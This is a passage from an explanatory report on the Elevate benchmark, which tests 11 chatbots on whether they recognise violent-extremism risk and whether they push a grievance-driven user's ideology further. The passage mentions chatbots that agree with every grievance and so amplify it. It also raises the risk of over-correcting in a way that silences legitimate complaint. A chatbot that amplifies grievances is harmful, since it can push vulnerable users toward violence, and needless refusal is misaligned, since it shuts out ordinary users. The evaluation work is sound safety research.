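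The benchmark is now called Elevate, and its first tests are finished. In *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?*, Jankowicz (2026) interviewed Mackenzie Rice of the foundation on 18 November about the team's tests of 11 chatbots. Some scenarios test whether a chatbot, when a user is looking for information, recognises a risk that should make it refuse or leave something out. Others test whether it makes the ideology of a user with a grievance more extreme.

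A chatbot could be good at refusing dangerous requests and still agree with every complaint that leads up to them, so it is sensible to keep the two apart. Rice told Jankowicz that most existing work on AI and terrorism had focused on practical help, such as attack planning, and that the team wanted to study how someone's motivation develops.

A chatbot fails a conversation if most of the judges vote that it failed. Rice said the team didn't require a unanimous vote because even specialists disagree about when a conversation about a grievance becomes dangerous. Split votes could be as useful to chatbot makers as the final scores. If every judge fails a reply, the maker should fix it, but if the judges split three to two, changing the model might also silence people who only wanted to complain.
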